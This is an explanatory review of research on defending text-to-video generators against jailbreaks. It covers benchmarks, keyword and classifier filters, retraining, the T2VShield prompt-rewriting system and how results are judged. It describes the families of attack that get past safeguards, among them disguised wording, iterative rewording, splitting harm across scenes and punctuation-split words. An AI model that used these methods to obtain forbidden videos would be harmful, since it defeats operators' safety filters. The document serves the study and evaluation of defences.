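# Defences for text-to-video models against jailbreaks, and whether they generalise across attacks

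## What a jailbreak of a video generator is, and where it can be stopped

A text-to-video model, or generator, is a program that produces a short video from a written description, the prompt. OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo and Kuaishou's Kling are commercial examples. Open-Sora and CogVideoX are open, meaning that anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Commercial operators forbid some kinds of video, such as explicit sex and graphic violence, and add safeguards to keep the generator from producing them. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past those safeguards and obtain a forbidden video. Since 2024 researchers have measured how often jailbreaks work and have proposed defences, mostly testing the defences on a few hundred prompts written in advance. Less research has examined whether these defences also work against kinds of jailbreak their designers had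 not seen.

### From prompt to video

Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a clean clip remains. Before denoising starts, a text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each word. At every denoising step, the unfinished clip passes through a stack of transformer blocks. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes each block as having self-attention, which keeps the frames consistent with one another, cross-attention, which brings in the words, and a small network that refines the result locally. The model works on the clip in compressed form, and a decoder turns it into ordinary frames after the last step.

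Cross-attention is where the words steer the picture. Each small patch of the clip has a query vector Q, and each word of the prompt has a key vector K and a value vector V. The block computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √D),

where D is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the match between a patch and each word into weights that add up to one, and the patch then receives the words' values mixed in those proportions. This happens again in every block at every step, so a harmful phrase has no single moment of effect at which a defender could cut it off. When Liang and colleagues compared 128 jailbreak prompts with 128 ordinary ones, the two groups drifted further apart in these features as denoising went on, most of all in the deeper blocks.

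A prompt also leaves most of the video unspecified. One sentence does not determine several seconds of movement, so the generator supplies the missing details from whatever its training makes plausible.

### Three places to intervene

A defence can act on the prompt, inside the generator, or on the finished video. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as *SafeCA*, sorts nine defences this way and notes what each one needs.

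| Place | What the defence works on | Access it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text, before any video exists | The text alone | Keyword filter, toxicity classifier |
| Generator | The weights, or the internal values during denoising | Weights or internal states | Retraining, unlearning, correction of the text vectors |
| Finished video | Frames, or a caption of them | The video alone | Image classifier, review by GPT-4o |

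Liang and colleagues mark the defences inside the generator as unsuitable for commercial systems. That is true for an outsider who wants to protect someone else's closed model, but not for the company that runs the model, which has full access to the weights.

Checking a prompt usually takes little compute. As *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, a check on the finished video comes after the operator has used all the compute needed to generate it, and it can withhold the clip but cannot redirect it towards a safe one. However, only a check at this stage works on what the generator actually made.

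Where a generator filters seems to have mattered in practice. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) was the first broad safety benchmark for video generators. An earlier version of the paper lists Pika as filtering only prompts, Stable Video Diffusion as filtering both prompts and videos, and Open-Sora as filtering neither. In the final version, prompts for pornography produced unsafe videos 22.4% of the time on Pika, 41.2% on Open-Sora and never on Stable Video Diffusion. Gen3, which checks its finished videos, also produced none, but it produced an unsafe video for every prompt about public figures because it did not check for them. These generators differ in much besides their filters, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

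### Two things "general" can mean

T2VShield is "model-agnostic", as Liang and colleagues call it, because it needs no access to the generator's weights or internal states, so an operator can attach it to any generator. This does not mean that it generalises across attacks. A list of forbidden words also works with any generator, but a reworded prompt gets past it on all of them. A change deep inside one generator might stop many kinds of attack there, yet be impossible to transfer to another. Tests on more generators are evidence that a defence is portable, but evidence that it generalises across attacks has to come from attacks that played no part in designing or tuning it.

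The formal definition of jailbreak risk in *SafeCA* makes the point neatly. It is the probability

R = Pr[ M(p) ∈ V_unsafe ], with p drawn from P_adv,

that is, the chance that the generator M, given a prompt p from some distribution of attack prompts, returns a video from the unsafe set. The attack success rate that papers report, the share of attack prompts that end in a video judged harmful, is an estimate of R on a sample. If P_adv changes, R can change too, with the generator and the defence exactly as they were. Kling shows how far such figures can move. Without any added defence its rate was 30.0% in the test by Miao and colleagues, 75.5% in T2VShield and 51.4% in TrajShield. Some of that gap may come from different versions of Kling, but the three teams also used different selections of prompts. (For a commercial service, "without defence" means with whatever safeguards the company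 already runs.)

### Attack families

It helps to group attacks by the assumption of the defender that they break. Four such families matter for the defences proposed so far.

- Disguise breaks the assumption that harm shows in the wording: the prompt asks for a forbidden scene in terms that look innocent.
- Search breaks the assumption that a filter's verdict survives rewording: a person or a program varies the prompt until the filter lets it through.
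- Splitting breaks the assumption that harm sits in one sentence or one scene: each part is acceptable alone, and only together do they describe the forbidden video.
- Omission breaks the assumption that the prompt states the harm at all: the generator supplies it as the scene unfolds.

One prompt can belong to several of these families. Search also overlaps with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes against the defended system, knowing how the defence works.

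A generator can add harmful content that the prompt leaves out even when no one is attacking it. Zou and colleagues give the example of a prompt about two men arguing, which the generator may extend into a fight because a fight is a plausible next event. They call this temporally emergent risk and distinguish it from explicit risk, which a reader could infer from the prompt. Their definitions use a static test, which a video fails if any frame v_t fails on its own, and a dynamic test, which it fails if any run of consecutive frames from t₁ to t₂ fails.

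The term covers two situations that call for different defences. In the case of the argument, the last frames are violent, so a frame-by-frame check could catch them, but the prompt contains nothing for a filter to detect. With the temporal risks in T2VSafetyBench, each frame is harmless and the harm lies in the order, as when a billboard shows the two halves of a swear word one after the other. A careful reader of the prompt could have stopped that video, because the prompt contains both halves, but a classifier working on single frames would miss it. T2VShield's threat model defines a successful jailbreak as a video with at least one frame above a risk threshold, which, taken literally, excludes the billboard video.

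### The two collections of test material

T2VSafetyBench divides harm into four categories with 14 aspects. Content risks are pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing content. Legal and rights-related risks cover public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity and copyright. Societal risks are illegal activities and misinformation. Temporal risks are actions that are unsafe only in sequence, an object that changes into something unsafe, and elements such as subtitles that become unsafe when linked over time.

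Of the benchmark's 5,151 prompts, Miao and colleagues took 2,841 from existing collections, had GPT-4 write 1,558, and obtained 752 by running attack methods designed for image and other diffusion models. Only the last group, fewer than 15% of the prompts, are jailbreaks in the strict sense. Most of the prompts are plain requests for harmful videos. The "real-world" part is also less natural than its name suggests, because the team wrote 665 of its prompts by hand to describe unsafe images. Another 1,787 come from a log of real users' prompts, but the team kept only those that a text classifier gave a probability above 0.8 of being unsafe. About a third of the benchmark was therefore selected partly because its wording looked harmful to a classifier, and such prompts are the easiest to catch for a defence that checks wording.

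Which prompts a paper draws from T2VSafetyBench matters a good deal, and two papers that report results on it chose differently. Liang and colleagues tested T2VShield on 280 prompts they describe as adversarial, 20 from each aspect. Zou and colleagues used 700 "naive" unsafe prompts, 50 from each aspect, to keep obfuscated wording from confusing their main comparison, and ran separate tests with attack methods.

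Miao and colleagues first tested nine generators: Pika 1.5, Gen3, Stable Video Diffusion, Kling, Ying, Vidu, Luma, Open-Sora 1.1 and Open-Sora-Plan 1.2. To reduce costs, they made one video for each of a subset of 689 prompts. GPT-4o classified between 22.3% (Open-Sora-Plan) and 58.0% (Open-Sora) of the videos as unsafe. Open-Sora-Plan has no means of detecting sexual content, and Miao and colleagues attributed much of its apparent safety to limited ability, because it often failed to render a recognisable public figure or trademark, or missed what a suggestive prompt implied. They concluded that risk would rise as generators improved. The newer models in TrajShield had undefended rates between 51.4% (Kling 2.1) and 90.7% (Sora 2), which fits the prediction, though the prompts were different.

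Attacks can also seem weak because the generator cannot follow the prompt. In the earlier version of their paper, Miao and colleagues found that attack prompts full of near-gibberish were less effective on Open-Sora, which could not make sense of them. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generators that take a starting image along with the text, similarly reports that existing jailbreaks sometimes made videos less unsafe because the models could not follow complicated instructions. Defences that read only text cannot check the starting image. *ConceptGuard* (2025) extended the small T2VSafetyBench subset to 2,085 test cases that combine text and an image.

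Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) built SafeWatch-Bench for a different purpose, to train and test their own detector of unsafe video, which shares the name *SafeWatch* with their paper. The dataset holds two million clips in six categories: sexual content, harassment, violence, deceptive information, illegal activities and extremism. One subset contains real footage from social media, other websites and older datasets, with some borderline but harmless clips added to provoke false alarms. The other contains generated clips. Because there were too many clips for people to label them all, one multimodal language model (a model that handles images as well as text) proposed a label and an explanation, other models supported or opposed it, and a stronger model decided whether they agreed. People then checked a sample from each batch and could send the batch back.

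Papers on defences for generators mostly use SafeWatch-Bench for its written descriptions of harmful videos, which they give to a generator as prompts. T2VShield and TrajShield each use 50. The descriptions were not written to evade a filter, and Liang and colleagues warn that some defences may succeed on them trivially. They are useful for testing a defence on openly harmful requests from another source, but of little use for testing it against jailbreaks.

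### Judging harm and quality

In most of this research, GPT-4o judges whether each video is harmful. Miao and colleagues give it one frame per second of video, the original prompt and a definition of the risk, and it returns a score from 0% to 100%. A score above 50% counts as unsafe. T2VShield reports the attack success rate, the GPT-4o risk score and a human score.

To check GPT-4o's judgements, Miao and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers to watch the full videos, with at least three volunteers per video. The correlation between GPT-4o's judgements and the volunteers' averaged 0.775. It was highest for public figures, at 0.896, and lowest for harm that depends on linking elements over time, at 0.627. GPT-4o is therefore least reliable on one of the risks that set video apart from images. Overall rates can hide this. For Pika, GPT-4o rated 48.6% of all videos unsafe and the volunteers 51.2%,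 but for harm that depends on linking elements over time, the figures were 43.1% and 18.1%. Zou and colleagues, who used a majority vote of three annotators, also found human and automatic totals within about two points of each other. Similar totals are reassuring, but they don't show whether the human and automatic ratings agreed on the same videos.

A defence that returned a blank video for every request would reduce the attack success rate to zero, so papers also measure how defences affect harmless requests. Three quality measures appear repeatedly.

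CLIP similarity uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space of vectors, to score how close the frames are to the prompt. Higher is better. Temporal consistency scores how smoothly the video runs from frame to frame, and again higher is better, although a clip in which nothing happens is perfectly smooth. Fréchet video distance compares a whole set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A video-recognition network turns each clip into a vector of features, and the distance between the two sets is

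‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, r stands for real and g for generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower means closer to real footage.

These numbers can only be compared within a single paper. Undefended generators score 0.158 and 0.299 on CLIP similarity in T2VShield and about 0.72 in TrajShield, probably more because the teams computed the measure differently than because the videos differed. Both teams took their 300 harmless prompts from MSVD, a collection of everyday clips with descriptions, and everyday scenes are easy for a defence to handle. None of these measures counts over-refusal, the blocking or altering of legitimate requests. The requests most at risk of it, such as a scene for a war documentary, are much more like harmful requests than anything in that sample.

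## Simple filters and retraining, tested on two sets of prompts

In April 2025, Liang and colleagues compared T2VShield with eight simpler defences on the same jailbreak prompts. They also tested a ninth, SAFREE, which works inside the generator and barely changed the rate. They used two open generators and two sources of prompts, so a reader can vary one at a time and see which results still hold.

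### How the eight defences decide

Three of the defences work on the prompt. The keyword list blocks a prompt x if any entry k of a list K occurs in it:

∃ k ∈ K such that k ⊆ x.

The rule compares strings of letters and ignores the sentence around them. Miao and colleagues describe broader filters that also block prompts whose vectors are close to those of a listed phrase, but the baseline does not include this extension.

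Splitting uses the same list, but it inserts a hyphen, full stop or asterisk into each listed word and passes the altered prompt to the generator instead of blocking it. This is presumably meant to make the word less meaningful to the text encoder.

The third prompt defence is Toxic-BERT, a small language model that estimates the probability H(x) that a text is toxic. The defence blocks the prompt if H(x) ≥ 0.5. Liang's team calls this "implicit meaning analysis", which overstates what the model does. Unitary, the company behind the model, trained it on data from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. According to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, the labels in that contest included "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". These labels describe online abuse, which is a different kind of text from a calm description of a crime scene.

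Another three defences check the finished video:

- The frame classifier takes ten evenly spaced frames and runs a small image network on each. One unsafe frame is enough to block the video.
- The caption check has a multimodal model describe the video in words. A second model then scores the description, and the defence blocks the video if any risk category, or a separate score for evasive wording, exceeds 0.7.
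- GPT-4o review gives GPT-4o one frame per second of video and blocks the video if the risk score it returns is 0.6 or higher.

The last two defences retrain the generator. Both use 300 harmless prompts with matching videos and 300 harmful prompts, 280 of them from T2VSafetyBench and 20 from SAFREE's dataset. CogVideoX generated the harmful videos.

Adversarial training teaches the generator to answer a harmful prompt with a fixed warning screen. Write G(x; θ) for the video that a generator with weights θ makes from prompt x, and L for the loss, a measure of how far that video is from a target. Training looks for the weights that achieve

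min over θ of { E[ L(G(x; θ), v) ] + E[ max over x̃ in A(x′) of L(G(x̃; θ), v_safe) ] }.

The first term keeps harmless prompts x tied to their matching videos v. In the second, A(x′) is the set of variants of a harmful prompt x′ made by replacing one word with a term from a dictionary of more than 80 sensitive terms. Training picks the variant for which the generator's output is furthest from the warning screen v_safe, then trains the generator to produce the warning screen for that variant. (In the paper's main text, the search keeps a swap that lowers the loss, which would select the easier variant, but in the supplement and the formula it selects the harder one.) The generator is therefore trained on small changes of vocabulary that make a prompt more openly harmful, whereas disguising a prompt makes it less openly harmful.

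Unlearning has no warning screen. It rewards the generator for getting harmful videos v′ wrong:

min over θ of { E[ L(G(x; θ), v) ] − E[ L(G(x′; θ), v′) ] }.

The subtracted term in this objective may have no upper limit. If the loss can keep growing, a generator can keep improving its total by making worse and worse videos, and only the first term protects harmless prompts. The supplement's pseudocode for unlearning omits that first term, so if the training run followed the pseudocode, nothing in the objective protected harmless prompts.

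### Results on CogVideoX, and the price of retraining

The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, that Liang and colleagues report. The T2VSafetyBench columns are based on 280 prompts and the SafeWatch columns on 50.

| Defence | CogVideoX, T2VSafetyBench | CogVideoX, SafeWatch | Open-Sora, T2VSafetyBench | Open-Sora, SafeWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 49.2 |
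| Keyword list | 44.1 | 25.4 | 42.1 | 31.4 |
| Toxic-BERT | 54.5 | not reported | 52.9 | not reported |
| Splitting | 47.3 | 29.6 | 52.1 | 32.5 |
| Frame classifier | 54.9 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 42.2 |
| Caption check | 53.9 | 46.9 | 48.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o review | 47.2 | 38.2 | 41.9 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0 | 5.0 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Unlearning | 0.1 | 0.0 | 45.2 | 31.4 |

Small differences in this table mean little. If each prompt counts as one trial, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way with 280 prompts and about 14 with 50. The rates are given to 0.1%, which is less than one prompt in 280, so they must average over several videos or several rounds of judging, but the paper does not give the number.

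On CogVideoX, none of the six filters and rewording rules brought the rate below 44%. Toxic-BERT's failure is the most surprising. It is part of Detoxify, the software library that Miao and colleagues used to pick out about a third of their benchmark as likely to be unsafe. A random draw from the whole benchmark should therefore have contained many prompts that Toxic-BERT blocks easily, yet the rate fell by only about one point. Perhaps the 280 test prompts, which Liang's team calls adversarial, came mostly from the other parts of the benchmark. Alternatively, the high-scoring prompts may be concentrated in a few of the 14 aspects, so that drawing 20 from each would include few of them. The paper does not establish the cause, so for now the 54.5% is weak evidence about toxicity classifiers in general.

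Retraining looked completely successful on the other set of prompts, but it made the videos from the 300 harmless prompts worse on two of three measures. Fréchet video distance, which is lower for more realistic footage, rose from 474.6 to 1268.0 after adversarial training and to 1469.5 after unlearning. CLIP similarity fell from 0.299 to 0.145 and 0.157 respectively, so the videos had largely stopped matching the prompts. Temporal consistency rose slightly, from 0.966 to 0.975 and 0.969.

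A generator that returned its warning screen for every request would produce much the same pattern, as would one that always returned a blur in the case of unlearning. The paper reports a severe loss of quality but does not describe what the retrained models showed for everyday prompts, so this explanation is a guess. Either way, a rate of 0.0% from a generator this degraded is not evidence that it had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

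The result also comes from a single retraining setup. Liang's team retrained for 100 rounds on 300 harmless clips, a small sample for preserving everything a generator can do. A larger set or a gentler schedule might have preserved more quality. Each retraining took 11 to 12½ hours on a single H100 processor, while checking 100 prompts against the keyword list took a tenth of a second.

The filters do not change the generator, so their quality scores on CogVideoX stay close to the original. The one exception, a distance of 48.5 for Toxic-BERT, must be a misprint, because a text filter cannot make videos ten times more realistic. The paper does not report how many of the 300 harmless prompts each filter blocked, so their over-refusal rates are unknown.

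### The same generator with openly harmful prompts

Without a defence, the undisguised SafeWatch prompts produce harmful videos less often than the T2VSafetyBench prompts, so the defences are easier to compare by the share of harmful videos each removed. On CogVideoX, the keyword list removed 21% with T2VSafetyBench prompts and 47% with SafeWatch prompts. Splitting removed 15% and 38%, respectively. GPT-4o review improved much less, from 15% to 20%, and the frame classifier removed about 2% at most on either set.

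The two defences that depend on the word list made the largest gains. The list works only to the extent that people who want a forbidden video use the words on it. Commercial services show the same dependence. When Miao and colleagues tested Kling, politically sensitive prompts produced an unsafe video only 3.3% of the time, which they attributed to a text filter that recognises political keywords. For violence, the rate was 35.6%. Political content often depends on a name or a symbol, which a list can include, whereas a beating can be described in ordinary words.

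The frame classifier has a different limitation, because it detects "NSFW" images, and models of this type usually deal with nudity. Only two of the 14 aspects in T2VSafetyBench, covering 40 of the 280 test prompts, are about sexual content. If the classifier recognises little else, even a perfect version would miss most of the harm in this test, however the prompts were worded.

Adversarial training left an attack success rate of 5.0% on SafeWatch prompts, and unlearning left 0.0%. Neither retraining had used prompts from this source, but the low rates do not establish that the defences generalise, because retraining also damaged ordinary videos. A generator that can no longer render a person cooking will also fail to render a person being stabbed, whatever the source of the prompt.

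### The same prompts on another generator

On Open-Sora, the retrained models were far worse at stopping harm. They produced forbidden videos for 34.3% of T2VSafetyBench prompts after adversarial training and 45.2% after unlearning, against 52.9% with no defence. Retraining also did less damage to the generator. Fréchet video distance rose from 639.1 to 747.1 with adversarial training and 919.4 with unlearning, but CLIP similarity did not fall, so the videos still followed their prompts. In this experiment, retraining eliminated harm only where it also badly damaged the generator.

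However, a greater loss of video quality did not always bring more safety. On Open-Sora, unlearning reduced quality more than adversarial training did and stopped fewer jailbreaks. The training data may explain this. The harmful videos v′ came from CogVideoX, and the paper mentions no second set for Open-Sora. If the team reused them, unlearning pushed Open-Sora away from another model's videos, which may look quite different from its own.

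Adversarial training of Open-Sora removed 35% of the harmful videos on T2VSafetyBench, which supplied its training prompts, and 21% on SafeWatch, as expected if the model had learned something specific to T2VSafetyBench. Unlearning removed more on SafeWatch (36%) than on T2VSafetyBench (15%). With only 50 SafeWatch prompts, neither difference is strong evidence.

The keyword list was much steadier across generators. On T2VSafetyBench prompts, it removed 21% of the harmful videos from CogVideoX and 20% from Open-Sora. This consistency is expected, because the list checks only the prompt and so blocks the same prompts whichever model is used.

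Splitting acts on the same words as the keyword list, so comparing the two shows how a generator handles a split word. On CogVideoX, blocking the affected prompts lowered the rate by 11.5 points, and splitting the words in them lowered it by 8.3. On Open-Sora, the reductions were 10.8 and 0.8 points. Open-Sora apparently either recognised the words despite the inserted punctuation or had enough information in the rest of the prompt to generate the scene. With SafeWatch prompts, however, splitting worked almost as well as blocking on both generators.

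The choice of generator affected the frame classifier's results more than the choice of prompts did. On the same prompts, it removed 1% of the harmful videos from CogVideoX and 17% of those from Open-Sora. Because it classifies images, its success depends on how each model's frames look.

### Training and test prompts from one benchmark

T2VSafetyBench supplied all 280 prompts in the main test and 280 of the harmful prompts used for retraining. Liang and colleagues describe both sets of 280 as random samples, but neither the paper nor its supplement says that they kept the two sets separate.

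The size of the overlap depends on which prompts were sampled. Two independent draws of 280 from all 5,151 prompts would share about 15, or 5% of the test. If both draws came only from the 752 prompts that attack methods produced, the expected overlap would be about 104, more than a third of the test. If the team used one sample for both purposes, the overlap would be complete.

Even if the two sets shared no prompts, the test would be lenient. The same people assembled both sets, using the same instructions to GPT-4 and the same three attack methods, so the test prompts were similar to those used for retraining. This affects only the two retraining defences, as none of the other six was trained on the benchmark. It makes the Open-Sora result look worse for retraining, since a third of these prompts still succeeded after adversarial training, despite the similarity.

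### GPT-4o as both filter and judge

GPT-4o judges whether a video counts as a successful jailbreak, and in the GPT-4o review it also decides whether to block the video. On CogVideoX with T2VSafetyBench prompts, this filter lowered the jailbreak success rate only from 55.6% to 47.2%, so about 85% of the videos that GPT-4o judged harmful had passed its own filter. This is surprising because one would expect the filter to block nearly everything that the same model would judge harmful.

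The paper attributes the weakness of all three video checks to harm often appearing in only a few frames, which a check that samples frames may miss. This could explain why a filter misses something a human viewer sees, but it doesn't explain a gap between the filter and the judge. The filter follows the T2VSafetyBench protocol of one frame per second, and the paper cites the same protocol for its scoring. The explanation also fits the frame classifier poorly, because the classifier uses ten evenly spaced frames, which is more than the judge is given for any clip shorter than ten seconds.

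Different thresholds cannot explain much either. The filter blocks at 0.6, while Miao and colleagues count a video as unsafe above 0.5, so a video scoring 0.55 would pass the filter but count as unsafe. But their instructions to GPT-4o define the scale in steps of 20 points, and a score of 60% is unsafe by both rules, so few videos should fall between the two thresholds.

Differences in GPT-4o's instructions might matter more. The benchmark's judge is told which risk to look for, whereas a working filter would have to check for all 14. The paper describes its filter's instructions only as "preset system prompts". If these were vaguer than the judge's, the filter had a harder task. Chance variation between two calls to GPT-4o may also contribute, but hardly enough to let 85% through. These possible explanations for the discrepancy are all conjecture.

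Human raters also found 40.3% of the videos harmful after the GPT-4o review, against 47.7% with no defence, so harmful videos did get past the filter and the result is not simply due to an overzealous judge. The paper does not show whether GPT-4o is poor at this task or was poorly instructed, so we can infer little from the 47.2% about how well a carefully instructed GPT-4o filter would do.

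## T2VShield: rewriting the prompt and checking the video

Liang and colleagues concluded from the simple filters' weak results that word lists cannot use the clues to a jailbreak prompt's purpose, and that checking sampled frames can miss brief harmful content. T2VShield therefore uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before generation, then checks the finished video at three time scales. It does not change the generator.

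### Rewriting in nine steps

A multimodal language model rewrites the prompt. Liang's team mostly used LLaVA, an open model with seven billion parameters, and gave it a nine-step form to fill in.

In the first three steps, the model identifies what literally happens in the scene, why someone might have written the prompt, and what effect the writer wanted. In the fourth, it picks one of eight labels: violence, self-harm, hate, sexual content, illicit activity, dangerous acts, transformation, or none. It then lists the exact words that create the risk and decides how to remove them, replace them or make them more abstract. After studying some examples, it checks for remaining risks and writes a single safe sentence. If it still finds a risk, it returns a notice that it has removed the content, and the generator never receives the prompt.

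With x for the original prompt and M for the language model, this comes down to

r = M_reason(x),

(E, S) = M_identify(r),

x′ = M_rewrite(x, E, S, N⁺, N⁻),

where r is the written reasoning, E the list of risky elements, S the strategy for dealing with them, and N⁺ and N⁻ the harmless and harmful examples.

The questions about intent should help against disguised prompts, because a model that has to explain a scene may recognise it even behind innocent wording. However, all the later steps depend on that explanation. If the model misreads the prompt in the first steps, it will probably approve its own rewrite too, because it also does the final check. The form puts that check before the final sentence, although the pseudocode puts it afterwards.

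The labels also fit some risks better than others. "Transformation" matches one of the temporal risks in T2VSafetyBench, in which an object changes into something unsafe, but no label covers copyright, public figures or politics. A language model may still remove a trademark, but the form contains no instruction to do so.

### Finding similar examples

Liang and colleagues argue that models given only abstract safety instructions often misunderstand what a safe rewrite should look like, so T2VShield supplies examples. The pool holds 860 pairs of a video and a text from SafeWatch-Bench, 143 harmless and 717 harmful. Each pair i has a text vector tᵢ and an image vector vᵢ, which averages CLIP's vectors for four frames. The similarity of two pairs is

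sim(i, j) = 0.7 · cos(tᵢ, tⱼ) + 0.3 · cos(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. The wording therefore counts for more than twice as much as the pictures.

T2VShield arranges the pairs in a graph. It links two harmful or two harmless pairs if their similarity exceeds 0.7, and uses a threshold of 0.3 for links between a harmful and a harmless pair. A new prompt has no video yet, so the search begins with its text vector tₓ. Each harmful example j receives the score

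score(j) = cos(tₓ, tⱼ) + 0.2 · (average similarity of j to the harmful examples linked to it).

The highest-scoring examples show the model what to avoid. T2VShield follows the strongest link from each one to a harmless example, which shows an acceptable version of a similar scene.

The second term favours examples from crowded parts of the graph. Linked examples have a similarity above 0.7, so if the average covers only those, the term adds between 0.14 and 0.2 to the score of any example with a link and nothing to the rest. An unusual kind of harm, represented by a single isolated example, would then need to match the prompt clearly better than a common kind to be chosen. This could matter for new attacks, though Liang and colleagues do not test it.

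### Checking the video at three scales

T2VShield checks the finished video at three scales: the whole video, overlapping clips of about 15 frames, and clips of about 5 frames. For each segment, an image classifier checks sampled frames for unsafe content. A captioning model also describes the segment, and text classifiers check the description for violations and evasive wording. If any check on any segment is positive, T2VShield marks the whole video as unsafe.

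The short clips are meant to catch brief events that a caption of the whole video might leave out. The whole-video caption is meant to catch harm that depends on order, such as a word split across two moments, because a five-frame clip is unlikely to contain all of it.

Checking so many segments also makes false alarms more likely. Even without overlap, a 60-frame video has 17 segments (the whole video, four 15-frame clips and twelve 5-frame clips). If each segment of a harmless video had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, T2VShield would block the video with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%. Errors on neighbouring clips are not independent, so the real figure could be well below this, but overlap adds segments, which pushes it up. Liang and colleagues do not report how many harmless videos the system blocks.

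### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose someone asks for a video of a drunk man swinging a bottle at a bouncer outside a nightclub. The language model notes that one man attacks another, that the writer probably wants a dramatic scene, and that the viewer should feel tension. It labels the prompt "violence" and lists the bottle swing as the risky element. Its strategy is to keep the confrontation without the attack.

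The search might return a description of a street brawl as the harmful example and, through the graph, a description of people talking outside a bar as the harmless one. The model then writes something like "A man argues with a bouncer outside a nightclub", finds no remaining risk, and passes the sentence to the generator.

The video may still be unsafe even though the rewritten prompt is safe. Zou and colleagues use a scene of an argument as an example of temporally emergent risk. If the man throws a punch in the last half-second, the image classifier may miss it, since such classifiers usually look for nudity. In that case, T2VShield would withhold the video only if the captioning model mentioned the punch when describing one of the short clips and the text classifier scored that description as violent.

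Liang's team published before-and-after pairs that show how far a rewrite can move from the request. A sorcerer strangling a cat becomes a witch petting one, which keeps much of the scene. A frightening clown becomes a smiling clown who waves at the viewer, and a walking monster becomes a man in a robe on a beach. T2VSafetyBench includes disturbing content among its risks, so these changes count as successes, though they would be over-refusal for someone making a horror film.

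### Results on five generators

The table gives the attack success rates and the human scores that Liang and colleagues report, in per cent.

| Test | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, T2VShield | Human score, no defence | Human score, T2VShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora, T2VSafetyBench | 52.9 | 17.2 | 56.0 | 19.6 |
| CogVideoX, T2VSafetyBench | 55.6 | 22.4 | 47.7 | not reported |
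| Open-Sora, SafeWatch | 49.2 | 16.8 | 54.3 | 18.2 |
| CogVideoX, SafeWatch | 47.8 | 12.3 | 52.0 | 13.0 |
| Pika | 31.3 | 14.7 | 32.3 | 14.2 |
| Luma | 28.7 | 14.2 | 28.1 | 14.9 |
| Kling | 75.5 | 9.1 | 74.4 | 11.3 |

T2VShield removed about half of the harmful videos on Pika and Luma, two thirds on Open-Sora with T2VSafetyBench prompts, and 88% on Kling. The simple filters all removed far fewer on each of these generators. Human ratings are within about three points of GPT-4o's in every test with a defence where both are reported, so the improvement does not depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

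Kling had the highest rate before the defence and the lowest after it. Prompt rewriting probably caused most of the drop, because the three simple video checks each lowered Kling's rate by less than two points. One possible explanation, which Liang and colleagues do not examine, is that Kling follows its prompts closely. It would then render both a harmful request and its safe rewrite faithfully, whereas a generator that follows prompts less closely might revert to a typical violent or sexual scene even after the rewrite.

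On 300 harmless prompts, T2VShield left the quality of Open-Sora's videos almost unchanged. CLIP similarity went from 0.158 to 0.163, temporal consistency from 0.972 to 0.989, and Fréchet video distance from 639.1 to 634.5. Retraining the same generator had raised that distance by at least 100. The language model also processes harmless prompts, so these figures are good evidence that it does little damage to everyday requests, but they are not good evidence about requests that resemble forbidden ones. The attack success rate treats refusals and safe replacement videos the same way, and the paper does not report how often each occurred.

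Liang's team also asked people to match soundtracks to videos made with Pika, with more than 30 participants in each group. Without a defence, participants chose the right soundtrack out of four 81.2% of the time, and with T2VShield 50.1%. On a yes-or-no version of the task, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 43.5%. The defended scenes had evidently changed enough to stop fitting the violent or threatening audio in many cases. But guessing among four soundtracks would give 25%, so 50.1% suggests that something of the original scene often remained. (The questionnaires also contained harmless videos, so not every answer concerns a rewritten scene.)

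### Which parts do the work

To measure what each component contributes, Liang and colleagues started with LLaVA alone and added the components in different combinations. They label these tests as using T2VSafetyBench prompts on Open-Sora.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| LLaVA alone | 51.1% |
| LLaVA and the video check | 42.2% |
| LLaVA and the reasoning steps | 44.7% |
| LLaVA, reasoning steps and examples | 29.7% |
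| Full system | 22.4% |

Asking a language model for a safer prompt, without the reasoning steps or the examples, barely lowered the rate. Adding the steps lowered it by 6.4 points, and adding the examples lowered it by another 15. The examples therefore matter more than the chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning that gives the method, "RiskTrace CoT", its name.

Checking the video at three time scales helps less than the design suggests. The video check lowered the rate by 8.9 points when added to LLaVA alone, and a simple frame classifier that looks at only ten frames lowered it by 9.1 points on the same generator. The starting rates differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that captions and short clips caught much that the frame classifier missed. After prompt rewriting, the video check still lowered the rate from 29.7% to 22.4%.

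A second comparison tested ways of choosing the examples. The crudest method, which showed the model the most similar item in the pool as a harmful example and the least similar as a harmless one, left a rate of 31.4%. A graph built from harmful examples alone left 28.2%, and a graph with both kinds left 26.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the model any examples. The full graph's advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because 26.3% seems to describe the same version of the system that scored 29.7% in the first comparison. Using 29.7%, the gap between the full graph and the crudest method is less than two points.

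The choice of language model had a large effect. The rate was 33.6% with Qwen, a model of two billion parameters. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek, it was 17.8% for one and 19.3% for the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. One passage attributes the 17.8% to DeepSeek, while the order of the names in another implies it was GPT-4o. T2VShield can be attached to any generator, but its effectiveness still depends on the quality of the rewriting model. Liang and colleagues argue that the examples reduce this dependence, but they don't compare weak and strong models with and without examples, which would be needed to test the claim.

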